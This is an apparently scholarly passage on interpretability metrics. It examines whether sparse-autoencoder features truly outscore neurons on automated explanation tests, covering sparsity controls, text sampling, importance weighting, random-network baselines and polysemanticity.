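Features also tend to be active less often than neurons. In Anthropic's one-layer model, features are typically active on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens, while many neurons are active on a large fraction of tokens. This difference could affect the scores even if a neuron and a feature had the same number of meanings. A simulator has less to predict when a unit is almost always at zero, and the protocols choose much of the scored text based on where the unit is active. Researchers have checked for this by making neurons sparser before scoring them, changing the scored text, and training models whose neurons are sparse from the start.

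### Neurons with a threshold

An SAE feature is a direction combined with a threshold. The encoder's bias is almost always negative, so the ReLU sets weak activity along the direction to zero. Neurons don't get this extra thresholding. In an earlier example, a neuron with one perfectly explained meaning scored only about 0.73 because of faint background activity. If we subtract 1 from each of its activations and set negative results to zero, nearly all of the background disappears and the score rises to almost 1. But a second meaning as strong as the first would remain. If background activity is the main reason neurons score low, adding a threshold should raise their scores a lot.

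Preliminary experiments on Pythia-70M tested this in the summer of 2023, before Cunningham and colleagues published their paper. The experiments used an MLP layer with 2,048 neurons and a dictionary of 2,048 features, with between 40 and 150 units of each kind scored. On top-and-random text, the features scored higher than the neurons and random directions. Giving the neurons and random directions a proportionally sized negative bias and a ReLU made no noticeable difference to their scores, or at most raised them slightly.

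The reverse test removed the bias from the features and kept only their directions. On top-and-random text, the features still scored well above neurons and random directions, but on random fragments alone, their explanations became almost useless for predicting activity. The threshold set by the bias therefore matters for the features, but their lead on the standard score comes mostly from the choice of direction.

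The threshold may also make the test harder, which would hide part of its benefit. The protocol accepts a random fragment only if the unit's activation varies in it. Once a threshold has removed the weak activity, the random fragments that still qualify tend to be about the same things as the top fragments. This makes the two groups harder for the simulator to tell apart and lowers the top-and-random score. The neurons' small improvement could therefore be the net result of cleaner activations and a harder test. The result also comes from only one layer and one dictionary, so it is suggestive at best.

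Cunningham and colleagues ran a related control on the residual stream. A PCA direction is active on one side of a plane through the origin, which is half of the space, while a feature's bias moves the plane outwards, so the feature is active in a smaller region. To match sparsity, they allowed only a fixed number of PCA or ICA directions to be active on each token, equal to the average number of active features in an SAE trained on the same layer. The difference in sparsity accounted for at most a small fraction of the SAE's advantage.

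Paulo and colleagues did something similar with neurons in two much larger models. They treated only the 32 or 256 most active neurons on each token as active and set the others to zero. Detection needs some step like this, because a neuron that is active on nearly half of all tokens is practically never silent for a whole 32-token passage, so there would be no inactive passages to show the judge. Each unit was then tested on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages, which gives neurons and features the same balance of text. The median scores were:

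| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP SAE with 262,000 features | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
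| SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Explanations assigned at random | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Cutting the number of active neurons by a factor of eight raised the scores by at most 0.03. The remaining gap is 0.11 to 0.17 in Gemma and about 0.25 in Llama, where the neurons score barely above random explanations. The SAE with random weights is also sparse, because only a fixed number of its entries are active on each token, but it scores about the same as Llama's neurons. Sparsity without well-chosen directions therefore raises scores very little on these tests.

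One objection is that even in the top-32 setting, the average neuron is active on more tokens than the average SAE feature. An MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so with only 32 active per token, the average neuron is active on 0.22% of tokens. The SAEs have more active features per token, though fewer than 60, but with even 60 of 262,000 active, the average feature would be active on only 0.02%. Matching that rate would mean keeping about three neurons active per token. Cutting from 256 to 32 neurons raised Llama's fuzzing score by 0.01 and left its detection score unchanged, so another cut of that size would probably not help much.

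### When top-and-random text favours dense units

The choice of text can also put features at a disadvantage. In the preliminary experiments of 2023, features in the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M scored no better on average than the stream's own coordinates when the top and random fragments were combined in a single correlation. When the two kinds of fragment were scored separately, the features beat every baseline on both.

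This happened because some coordinates stay high across an entire fragment. A few, for instance, are strongly active throughout text that is mostly numbers. The explanation "numeric values, sequences, and lists" distinguishes such a fragment from a random one but doesn't predict which tokens inside it have higher activations. Distinguishing the fragments is enough because most of the variance in the mixed sample lies between them.

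Suppose half of the scored fragments have a mean activation of 8 and the other half a mean of 1. Within every fragment, activations vary around the mean with a standard deviation of 2. A simulator recognises the numeric fragments and predicts 8 for every token in them and 1 for every token elsewhere. Its predictions have a variance of 3.5² = 12.25, which is also the part of the true variance they account for. The remaining variance within fragments is 2² = 4, so the score is

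$$r = \sqrt{\frac{12.25}{12.25 + 4}} \approx 0.87$$

That score is higher than almost any in OpenAI's original dataset, even though the simulator has no information about individual tokens. If we scored only the top fragments, the simulator would predict the same value for every token, so the correlation would be undefined.

The same shortcut barely raises the score for a sparse feature. If a feature has an activation of 10 on one token in each 64-token top fragment and zero everywhere else, a simulator that marks whole fragments would score about 0.09. To score well, it has to find the right token. Mixing top and random text therefore makes it easier to score well on units that follow the topic of a passage than on units that respond to single words. In this layer, that effect was large enough to hide the features' advantage completely.

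It is hard to say how common the problem is. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the coordinates did no better than random directions, so the effect may depend on details such as the treatment of negative activations. But any neuron that stays active across a passage could benefit in the same way, so some high neuron scores on top-and-random text may reflect little more than topic recognition.

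### Random text

Random-only scoring avoids this shortcut, since no fragment is chosen for its high average activity. When Cunningham and colleagues repeated their residual-stream comparison on random fragments alone, all the scores fell significantly, as OpenAI had seen with neurons. The features still scored higher than the baselines, most clearly in the early layers. So their advantage in that study doesn't depend on including their strongest activations in the test.

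Cunningham and colleagues expect this comparison to understate the features' lead, because small random samples miss more of a sparse unit's activity. But the rule that every fragment must contain some variation tends to overstate it. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 must be active at least once in any 64-token fragment that qualifies, so it is active in the scored text at more than 150 times its normal rate. The rule has little effect on a neuron that is active on nearly half of all tokens, because its activity varies in almost any fragment.

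Random-only scores can greatly overrate overly broad explanations of very sparse features. Suppose an explanation fits every token on which the feature is active, but also one in a thousand of the tokens on which the feature is inactive. In 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, the simulator correctly marks the one active token and wrongly marks ten inactive ones. Precision is 1/11, recall is 1, and the score is about 0.30. A qualifying fragment contains one active token and, on average, only 0.06 false alarms, so precision rises to 0.94 and the score to 0.97.

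The two biases have different causes, and nobody has measured which is larger. Features also outscore neurons on random fragments, which is evidence that top-activating text alone didn't create the gap, but we can learn little from the size of that lead.

The weak correlation between a feature's skew and its score, mentioned earlier in connection with superposition, is also relevant to sparsity. Cunningham and colleagues measured both skew and kurtosis, which is high when extreme values account for much of the variance. For a rare unit that is simply on or off, both roughly measure sparsity. If such a unit is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, its skew is about $1/\sqrt{p}$ and its kurtosis about $1/p$, so a unit active on one token in 10,000 has ten times the skew of a unit active on one in 100.

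Skew and kurtosis predict scores poorly, which is evidence against sparsity alone producing high scores. The correlation for skew is about 0.2 in both the paper's text and its table. The correlation for kurtosis is 0.24 in the text but 0.15 in the table, with no way to tell which is right. Even a correlation of 0.24 would account for only about 6% of the variance in scores.

The correlations are weaker evidence against the sparsity explanation than they seem, because they come from comparing SAE features with each other, and nearly all of those are already sparse. Sparsity might make a big difference between neurons and features but matter little among features, just as height matters in basketball but predicts little about who scores most within a professional team.

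### Weighting the sample back to ordinary text

Anthropic's simulation test mixed ten random examples with fifty selected using the unit's activations. Anthropic tried to correct for this selection, while keeping the strong activations, by using *importance weighting*, which counts each token in proportion to how common its kind is in ordinary text. Tokens from the random examples get a weight of 1. Tokens from a given interval of the activation range get a weight equal to the unit's density multiplied by the share of its activity that falls in that interval.

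After this correction, many features scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed much less. This appears to be the strongest evidence against the claim that features are easier to explain, because weighting by frequency is the standard way to remove a sampling bias.

The ten random examples contain 90 tokens, with a total weight of 90. For a feature with a density of one in 10,000, the other 450 tokens have a combined weight of at most 0.045. The feature's score therefore depends almost entirely on the 90 random tokens, and an explanation gets almost no credit for predicting the tokens that activate the feature. Because the feature should be silent on nearly all of the random tokens, a single false alarm lowers the score a great deal.

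Neurons are active more often than features in random text. On average, 88% of a feature's activations in the random examples were zero, compared with 54% of a neuron's. Out of 90 random tokens, a feature would therefore be active on about 11 and a neuron on about 41. Anthropic suggests that neurons keep their scores because they are more polysemantic and so have more nonzero activations, which means an explanation is tested on both what activates the neuron and what doesn't.

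These percentages are hard to reconcile with the reported densities. A feature that is active on at most one token in a thousand should be zero on at least 99.9% of random tokens, not 88%. The random examples must contain far more feature activity than ordinary text, so even the weighted scores may not describe ordinary text. The contrast between features and neurons is still clear, but the exact percentages may be unreliable.

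Neither way of weighting the text is neutral. Suppose we have explanations for a feature active on one token in 10,000 and a neuron active on 46% of tokens. Each explanation covers all of its unit's activity and wrongly predicts activity on one in a thousand inactive tokens. If the text is weighted to match ordinary text, the feature scores 0.30 and the neuron scores above 0.99. If it is weighted so that each unit is active on half of the tokens, both score above 0.99.

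Which weighting is better depends on the purpose. Someone searching a large body of text for a rare topic needs to know about false alarms, because ten for every correct hit would make the search tedious. Weighting by frequency reveals false alarms that balanced text hides. But someone who wants to know what a feature responds to will learn little from a frequency-weighted score, because it mostly tests whether the explanation predicts zero on unrelated text. As Anthropic points out, such a score favours overly restrictive explanations that predict zero almost everywhere.

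When comparing neurons with features, frequency weighting makes it harder for sparse units to score well, whatever they represent, while balanced text again gives broad explanations scores that are too high. Reporting precision and recall separately would help here too, if the units had similar densities.

### Models trained to have sparse neurons

Setting a neuron's weak activations to zero before scoring hides them from the simulator, but the network still uses them. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) made the network itself sparse. They trained five-layer language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. In each MLP layer, only the $K$ most active neurons keep their activations. The rest are set to zero before they affect the output, both during training and afterwards. In the main model, each layer has 8,192 neurons and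 $K$ is 8, so the average neuron is active on about 0.1% of tokens.

The score was a form of detection. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o mini wrote a description from the neuron's strongest activations and then used it to classify 20 new passages, 10 that activated the neuron and 10 that did not. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Mean score | 95% interval |
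|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, smallest | 256 | No limit | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |

The dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer predicts text about as well as the sparse model, but its neurons score 0.26 lower. Making the dense model as wide as the sparse one closes about a quarter of that difference, and the rest comes from the limit on active neurons. This is the best evidence so far that sparsity can produce high scores without an SAE. However, ordinary neurons' scores barely rose when Paulo and colleagues made them sparse after training, so neurons seem to become easy to describe only when the network is trained with the limit in place.

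Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons by hand, at several levels of activation, and found a specific concept for each. One activates on planning verbs such as "brainstorm", another on the moral at the end of a story, and another on loud noises.

Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion in 2023, when its models with a single active neuron still had polysemantic neurons. Both results may be right, because the incentive to combine meanings depends on a shortage of neurons. Anthropic's example had one neuron for four contexts. With three neurons, three of the contexts could each have their own neuron and the fourth could be represented by no activity, which would remove the reason to combine them. Children's stories contain a limited range of ideas, and 8,192 neurons per layer may be enough to cover most of them, but this is less clear for a model trained on the whole web.

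The test is also easier than Anthropic's. It samples active passages in proportion to their activation strength, so a weak second meaning would seldom appear. Silent passages may also be easier to recognise for a neuron that is active on one token in a thousand than for one that is active much of the time. An earlier attempt at sparse neurons shows why this matters. It used SoLU, an activation function that reduces average activity without forcing it to zero, and its developers noted that this can make polysemantic neurons look cleaner than they are. The limit on active neurons is stricter than SoLU because the model can't use any activity the limit removes. But the study used the same random seed for every model. It also scored no SAE features on the same text, so it can't show whether trained sparsity matches an SAE.

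The argument about counting sentences also applies to the sparse model's high scores. The sparse model needs eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model with the same loss, and so eight times as many descriptions. The dictionary that Anthropic studied most closely has the same ratio of features to neurons.

### Why controlling for sparsity can hide polysemanticity

A neuron may be dense because it has many meanings. If it has $K$ meanings that never occur together, and each occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens, then it is active on a fraction $Kp$ of tokens. Controlling for sparsity by comparing only neurons and features with equal densities would therefore leave out the neurons with the most meanings. The gap would shrink because the comparison had excluded the polysemanticity it was meant to measure.

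Korznikov and colleagues took one layer of the sparse model, with its 8,192 specialised neurons, and trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate it. The dense layer copied the output fairly well, with a normalised squared error of 0.078. They compared which neurons were active in the two layers. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense ones, and each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse ones.

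One dense neuron combines four sparse neurons with unrelated roles. One is active on the word "own" and promotes words for parts of the body, another is active on "they" and promotes verbs, and the other two promote words such as "again" and expressions of time. A dense neuron's weights also resemble a weighted average of its sparse counterparts' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled version.

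If the 150 sparse neurons are each active on 0.1% of tokens and never overlap, a dense neuron that combines them is active on about 15% of tokens. In this case, compression causes both density and polysemanticity. The dense and sparse layers compute nearly the same function, so the difference between their neurons must come from how many neurons each layer has and how many can be active at once.

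The dense layer was trained only to imitate the sparse one, which is not how ordinary language models learn. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that neurons score low only because the test is harder for dense units. When a dense neuron combines 150 different responses, one short explanation won't fit it, whichever text is scored.

### Dense SAE features

Not every dense unit is a mixture, however. Some SAE features are dense even though training penalises activity. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. To test whether these features are a by-product of SAE training, they removed the directions spanned by the dense features from a layer's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they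 instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparser features, the new SAE learned dense features again. The dense features therefore seem to come from the network's own activity.

Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A feature's activation can't be negative, so the SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. An explanation of one feature then describes only one end of the scale.

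Sun and colleagues identified several roles for these features, and many are difficult to capture with a sentence about the input text:

- **Position.** Some features track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole input. The words themselves hardly matter, and a short excerpt from the middle of a document doesn't show where the document began.
- **First letters.** In the last layers, some features promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. For one feature, active on 16% of tokens, 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with "R". The text before such words has no obvious common theme.
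- **Confidence.** Some features lie in directions that have almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts, but they change how certain the prediction is. A larger value there increases the overall size of the residual stream. The model then scales everything down before its output, which makes the probabilities more even.
- **Current topic.** In the middle layers, some pairs of features seem to keep track of the main idea in a passage, whatever that idea is.
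- **Word class.** In early layers, some features are active mostly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to function words.

The last of these is easy to describe in a sentence, but its score would still be modest. Knowing whether a word belongs to one of the four classes predicts whether the feature is active with an AUC of about 0.8, which for a yes-or-no predictor means the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by about 0.6. If half of all tokens belong to those classes, the correlation with the feature's on-off activity can't exceed about 0.6, even if the simulator makes no mistakes.

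The topic-tracking features raise a harder problem. In one text, a pair of features in layer 12 separates facts about casinos from a search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separates healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that the pair may have one function, acting as a kind of register that marks which of the current ideas is active. But an explainer given excerpts from both texts would reasonably describe each feature as having several unrelated meanings, and that description would be correct by the usual definition of polysemanticity.

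They tested this by strengthening one feature of a pair while the model was writing and asking a judge which feature's examples the new text resembled more. The judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same context, and 53% to 80% when they came from other contexts. The features' effects therefore depend on the context, as a register's would, although this doesn't rule out some general property that nobody has managed to describe.

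Whether such a feature is monosemantic depends on whether "meaning" refers to the text that activates it or to its role in the network. A simulation score is based only on the text, so it would make the feature look polysemantic under either definition. The same could be true of some neurons, since earlier researchers have found neurons that track position or regulate confidence. A dense neuron with a low score may combine 150 unrelated responses, or it may do one simple thing that can't be inferred from the surrounding words.

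How often each happens is unknown. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features they found, and they think some of the others may be noisy combinations of sparse features. Dense features are so rare that they hardly affect an SAE's average score. Layer 25 has only about a hundred, in a dictionary of many thousands. Neurons are dense far more often, so if density lowers scores, it lowers mainly the scores of neurons.

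## Whether the score reflects the network or the tool that decomposes it

Neurons are part of the network, but SAE features come from training a separate model, the SAE, on the network's activations. A high-scoring feature may reflect something the network learned, or a pattern in the text that an SAE would have picked out of almost any network's activations.

A control can help show whether a score reflects the network or the SAE. Researchers train the same kind of SAE on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and score the resulting features the same way. If those features score as well as features from the trained network, a high score doesn't show that the SAE found meanings the trained network had learned.

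### The shuffled one-layer model

Anthropic ran this control on its one-layer model by randomly shuffling the entries within each weight matrix. The shuffled model has the same weight values as the trained one, but in random order, so any difference in results must come from how training arranged them.

The shuffled model's higher median on the simulation test combines scores from two groups of features. The first group, *single-token features*, responded to one token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. The second group was active on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts, such as LaTeX or program code, and the team couldn't find interpretations of these features that made much sense. This second group scored about as well as neurons.

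Single-token features are trivial to simulate, because a simulator given the explanation "the word 'file'" only has to mark each "file". They also make the hardest part of Anthropic's test easy, the twenty examples that show a unit's top tokens in other contexts. If a feature is active on "file" in every context, the simulator can get these examples right by marking "file" there too.

The trained model also has single-token features, but fewer than the shuffled model. Anthropic counted a feature as single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 examples from the feature's top activation interval. In the shuffled model, these features often responded to the same token even in their weakest interval, which made them even easier to predict. Among the other features, the trained model's scored higher.

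The proportion of single-token features can therefore reverse the overall ranking of the two models. As an invented example, suppose 60% of the shuffled model's features are single-token and score 0.9, while the rest score 0.2. In the trained model, 30% are single-token and score 0.8, while the rest score 0.5. The shuffled model has the higher median, 0.9 against 0.5, although its other features score much lower than the trained model's.

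Outside the single-token group, shuffled features score about the same as neurons, and trained features score higher than both. So these features outscore neurons only when the network has been trained. Single-token features would have much of their lead over neurons even without that training.

Human ratings favoured the trained model, but the rubric made this likely. Shuffled features got zero for output tokens, so even a perfectly clear one could score at most 11 of 14 points, below the trained model's median of 12.

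The output-token test has a similar limitation. The shuffled model scored at chance, which Anthropic calls unsurprising because random weights can't connect a feature to suitable next tokens.

### Untrained networks with up to 6.9 billion parameters

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the control on much larger models. They used the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the residual stream at many layers. Each dictionary had 64 times as many entries as the stream has coordinates, with 32 active per token. They compared five versions of each model:

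- the trained model;
- the model at initialisation, before any training;
- a model with every weight matrix redrawn from a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix;
- the same, but keeping the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and the output matrix;
- a noise control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looks different every time it occurs.

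Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 random features from each SAE, then scored the explanations by fuzzing, measured as AUC (0.5 is chance). In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Scoring by detection gave similar results. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed as the models grew.

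The result held when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text, and when they varied the dictionary size. They also tested a very small dictionary on Pythia-1B, with only twice as many entries as coordinates and four active entries per token. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but the scores stayed similar. So the score is a poor guide to both the dictionary's quality and whether the network has been trained.

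Heap and colleagues say Anthropic's automated scores were effective at separating trained one-layer models from random ones. That matches the results of the output-token test but not the simulation test, so the two studies agree more closely than this description suggests.

They also agree on what the random models' features are like. To measure how far a feature depends on one token, Heap and colleagues took its strongest examples and calculated the share $p_v$ of its activation that falls on each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The entropy of those shares is

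$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

A feature active only on the token "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way.

Individual features show the difference more clearly than averages. In the randomised models, explanations scored worse for features that responded to a wider range of tokens. This trend was weaker in the trained models, where some features responded to many different tokens and still scored well. Claims about learned meanings depend on these features, but an average over all features hides them.

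A single-token feature can have more than one meaning. One feature in a randomised model responds to the token "Stark" in the name of a Mississippi town, in the name of a lighting company and in "Tony Stark". Another responds to "Christian" in "Hans Christian Andersen" and in a phrase about Christian leaders. A simulator could predict either feature's activations almost perfectly from the spelling, and the score would not show that the token's uses are unrelated.

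### Why random networks have features that are easy to describe

A random network still receives ordinary text. Each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary has its own embedding, but the embeddings have only a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions, so they overlap. Only one token occurs at each position. The conditions that superposition requires therefore exist before any training.

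Random weights needn't destroy this structure. Suppose the activations have the form $x = Dz + \epsilon$, where $z$ is a long list with few nonzero entries, $D$ gives each entry its direction and $\epsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\epsilon$$

The random layer changes the directions but not the sparse list $z$. An SAE may therefore recover much the same entries after the layer as before it, provided the layer doesn't merge their directions.

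Heap and colleagues also considered whether random layers can create sparse structure. They passed artificial data through a small random network and trained SAEs on its outputs. The SAEs could describe the outputs with few active entries almost as efficiently when the inputs were plain noise as when the inputs had real sparse structure. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

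The noise control suggests that high scores require consistent tokens. It uses the trained model's weights, but its features score near chance because a word no longer has a consistent embedding. This means an SAE can't produce describable features from just any activations.

Comparisons in which tokens matter less give a different result. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess-playing transformers, in which SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They note that many concepts in language are rare, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily so.

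*The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for features in a model's raw dimensions without fitting an SAE, also finds a clear difference between trained and random models. Three trained models score 0.76 to 0.84, while random models with the same architectures score 0.60 to 0.68. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings, which survive random projection. These scores aren't comparable with fuzzing scores, but the result suggests that not every interpretability test fails to separate trained from random networks.

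### Random parts inside the autoencoder

The opposite control keeps the trained network and randomises the SAE. The fully random SAE that Paulo and colleagues tested scored close to random explanations, so the tool needs training of its own. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests intermediate cases, with SAEs trained on layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps each feature's output direction at its random starting value.
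- The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
- The *frozen encoder* fixes the random direction that determines when each feature is active, so only its threshold and the decoder can learn.

The interpretability test was a form of detection on 200 features per SAE, with 50 active and 50 inactive passages for each. In Gemma, the soft-frozen version had a mean accuracy of 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures), compared with 0.90 for full training. The paper concludes that high interpretability scores can arise without meaningful features.

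But the soft-frozen decoder is a weak control for this score. Detection depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder trains freely in this version. The decoder is also only loosely constrained. A cosine of 0.8 with its original direction allows a feature's direction to turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the original. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

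The frozen encoder is a better control because it fixes the direction that determines a feature's activity. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. The fully trained features had a mean score of 0.90, which implies that at least two thirds of them scored above 0.7. With fewer, the mean would be lower even if every feature above 0.7 had a perfect score. So the test separates learned activity from random activity, though a notable share of random directions in a trained network also score above 0.7.

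Full training also does better on the paper's other measures more often than its summary suggests. Over three training runs each, full training was significantly better than the frozen versions in 21 of 30 comparisons on *sparse probing*, which tests whether a single feature can identify a known concept, and in 20 of 30 on an editing test. The paper describes the remaining cases as roughly a quarter, but they are 19 of 60, or nearly a third. With only three runs, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equal. The interpretability scores come from a single run, so they have no significance test.

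*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey that compares these controls, adds that the choice of test matters. One test uses the circuit with which a model completes a sentence with the right person's name, and checks whether changing a few features can control the answer. Trained dictionaries did markedly better than the frozen decoder on this test. The survey also describes a SAEBench result in which a random model scored higher than a trained one. That score is relative to the accuracy of simple classifiers on the same model, and the random model's classifiers were much less accurate to begin with.

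The most worrying result in *Sanity Checks* comes from artificial data with known features. Each activation was a 100-dimensional sum of about 20 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%. The artificial features were independent, unlike those in a real network, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them.

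### A stronger encoder on the same activations

Scores can also change when the network stays the same and only the tool improves. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared three ways of decomposing the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. They used a standard SAE, an autoencoder with an extra hidden layer in its encoder, and *sparse coding*, which searches for the best combination of dictionary entries separately for each token. All three had 16,896 dictionary entries and a linear decoder.

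GPT-4o explained 500 features from each method and then judged which of about ten new passages activated each one. The median F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was about 0.6 for both the standard SAE and sparse coding, and 0.83 for the multilayer encoder. All three methods decomposed activations from the same network, so the difference in scores must come from how they did it.

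These scores should be interpreted with some caution. With five active and five inactive passages, a judge that always answered "active" would get an F1 of 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1), which is higher than the standard SAE's median. The published significance test also contains an error, because its statistic is 1,856 and the maximum for a test of this kind on 1,500 features is 1,499. In addition, the explainer saw only each feature's ten strongest activations. O'Neill and colleagues say the multilayer encoder's advantage needs further investigation.

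Theoretical work suggests that a better encoder would find different features. A standard SAE computes each entry separately, without comparing it with the others. O'Neill and colleagues prove that such an encoder can't recover every sparse combination of features from fewer dimensions, even where recovery is possible in principle. An extra layer lets the encoder compare competing explanations of the same activations before setting which entries are active.

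Anthropic worried that stronger methods would have this extra power. If the network can't separate two features, a high score for them would show only that the encoder can read the text's structure from the activations.

O'Neill and colleagues reply that a simple encoder is too restrictive, because a layer's activations are the product of many rounds of attention and MLP computation. This explains how the activations could come to have complex structure, but not whether later layers can extract it, which is the worry. The worry is serious for Anthropic's one-layer model, where only linear steps follow the MLP's neurons. In GPT-2 Small, several layers follow the activations, and together they may extract more than a standard SAE can. Fitting the multilayer encoder to an untrained GPT-2 would show how much of the rise to 0.83 depends on training. Removing the encoder's features from the trained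 model would test whether later layers use them.

### Adding a control and a filter

These scores contain some information about the network. Outside the single-token group, Anthropic's trained features scored higher than the shuffled ones, and only the trained Pythia models had features that combined high entropy with high scores. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't establish that an SAE has found learned features. They originally titled their paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and the new title moves the criticism from the tool to the metrics.

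Even if only the narrower claim holds, the average score for SAE features, which is often used on its own, means little without the average for a matching random network. Both averages need to be reported separately for single-token features and for other features.

Anthropic's definition of a single-token feature is too crude to be a good filter. A feature for "the" in machine-learning text would count as single-token because its largest activation is always on "the". But its activation also depends on context, and it affects the output differently from other features for "the". Removing it would discard evidence of something the network learned.

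Another possible filter is to keep only features that reappear when the SAE is trained again from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have little effect and respond mostly to rare surface forms. But stability can't replace a random-network control, since a feature for a common word might reappear every time even in an untrained network. Instability also doesn't prove that a feature is meaningless. The paper shows with artificial data that SAEs can find the same small subspace in every run but divide it into different features.

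A more direct filter would compare each explanation with a lookup table that predicts a unit's average activation for each token, regardless of context. In the earlier example, a unit responds to "stop" only after a negation. The table assigns the same value to both occurrences of "stop", so it scores 0.66 on that text, while the full explanation scores 0.98. For a feature that is active on every "file", the table would already score close to 1, so the explanation could barely improve on it. The same comparison could be applied to neurons to measure how much of the score gap between neurons and features remains after discounting what word identity alone predicts.

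## Whether high-scoring features have only one meaning

A feature can reflect something the network learned and still have several meanings. Cunningham and colleagues list five layer 1 features. The highest-scoring one, at 0.57, is active on the number 5 and, more weakly, on personal names and some nouns, according to GPT-4's explanation. The other four explanations each describe roughly one thing.

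GPT-4 may have been wrong about the names, and we can't tell from the score whether mentioning them helped. The ceiling formula shows that leaving them out might lower the score only a little. Suppose the feature activates at 10 on each 5 and at 3 on each name, and names are four times as common as 5s. Names then make up four fifths of the tokens that activate the feature, but an explanation that mentions only the number 5 could still score 0.86.

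### Two meanings in one explanation

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) criticise yes-or-no tests such as detection, using a hypothetical feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of all tokens. A random sample of test passages would probably mention neither, so a judge who always answers "inactive" would get every passage right, whatever the explanation.

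The detection tests described earlier avoid this by including passages that activate the unit. If the two meanings are equally common and equally strong, and the judge or simulator makes no mistakes, the scores work out as follows:

| Test | "Socrates" | "Socrates or Los Angeles" |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, random passages with no activity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Detection, 4 of 14 passages active | 0.86 | 1.00 |
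| Detection, half of the passages active | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Simulation on ordinary text | 0.71 | 1.00 |

An explanation that leaves out Los Angeles scores lower on every test but the first. But once the explanation names both meanings, having two meanings doesn't lower the feature's score on any test. Zhang and Wang conclude that automated scores measure whether an explanation can convey a feature's meanings, not how many there are. A feature with five unrelated meanings can score as high as a feature with one if the explanation lists all five.

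A high simulation score alone doesn't show that a feature has only one meaning. Someone also has to read the explanation and judge whether it describes one thing. Even then, the explanation may leave out meanings that activate the feature only weakly.

### Strong and weak activations

In the blinded ratings of features from the one-layer model, strong activations fitted the annotator's interpretation of a feature better than weak ones did. Anthropic doesn't claim that its features are completely monosemantic, and it acknowledges that there may be some polysemanticity in the weak activations.

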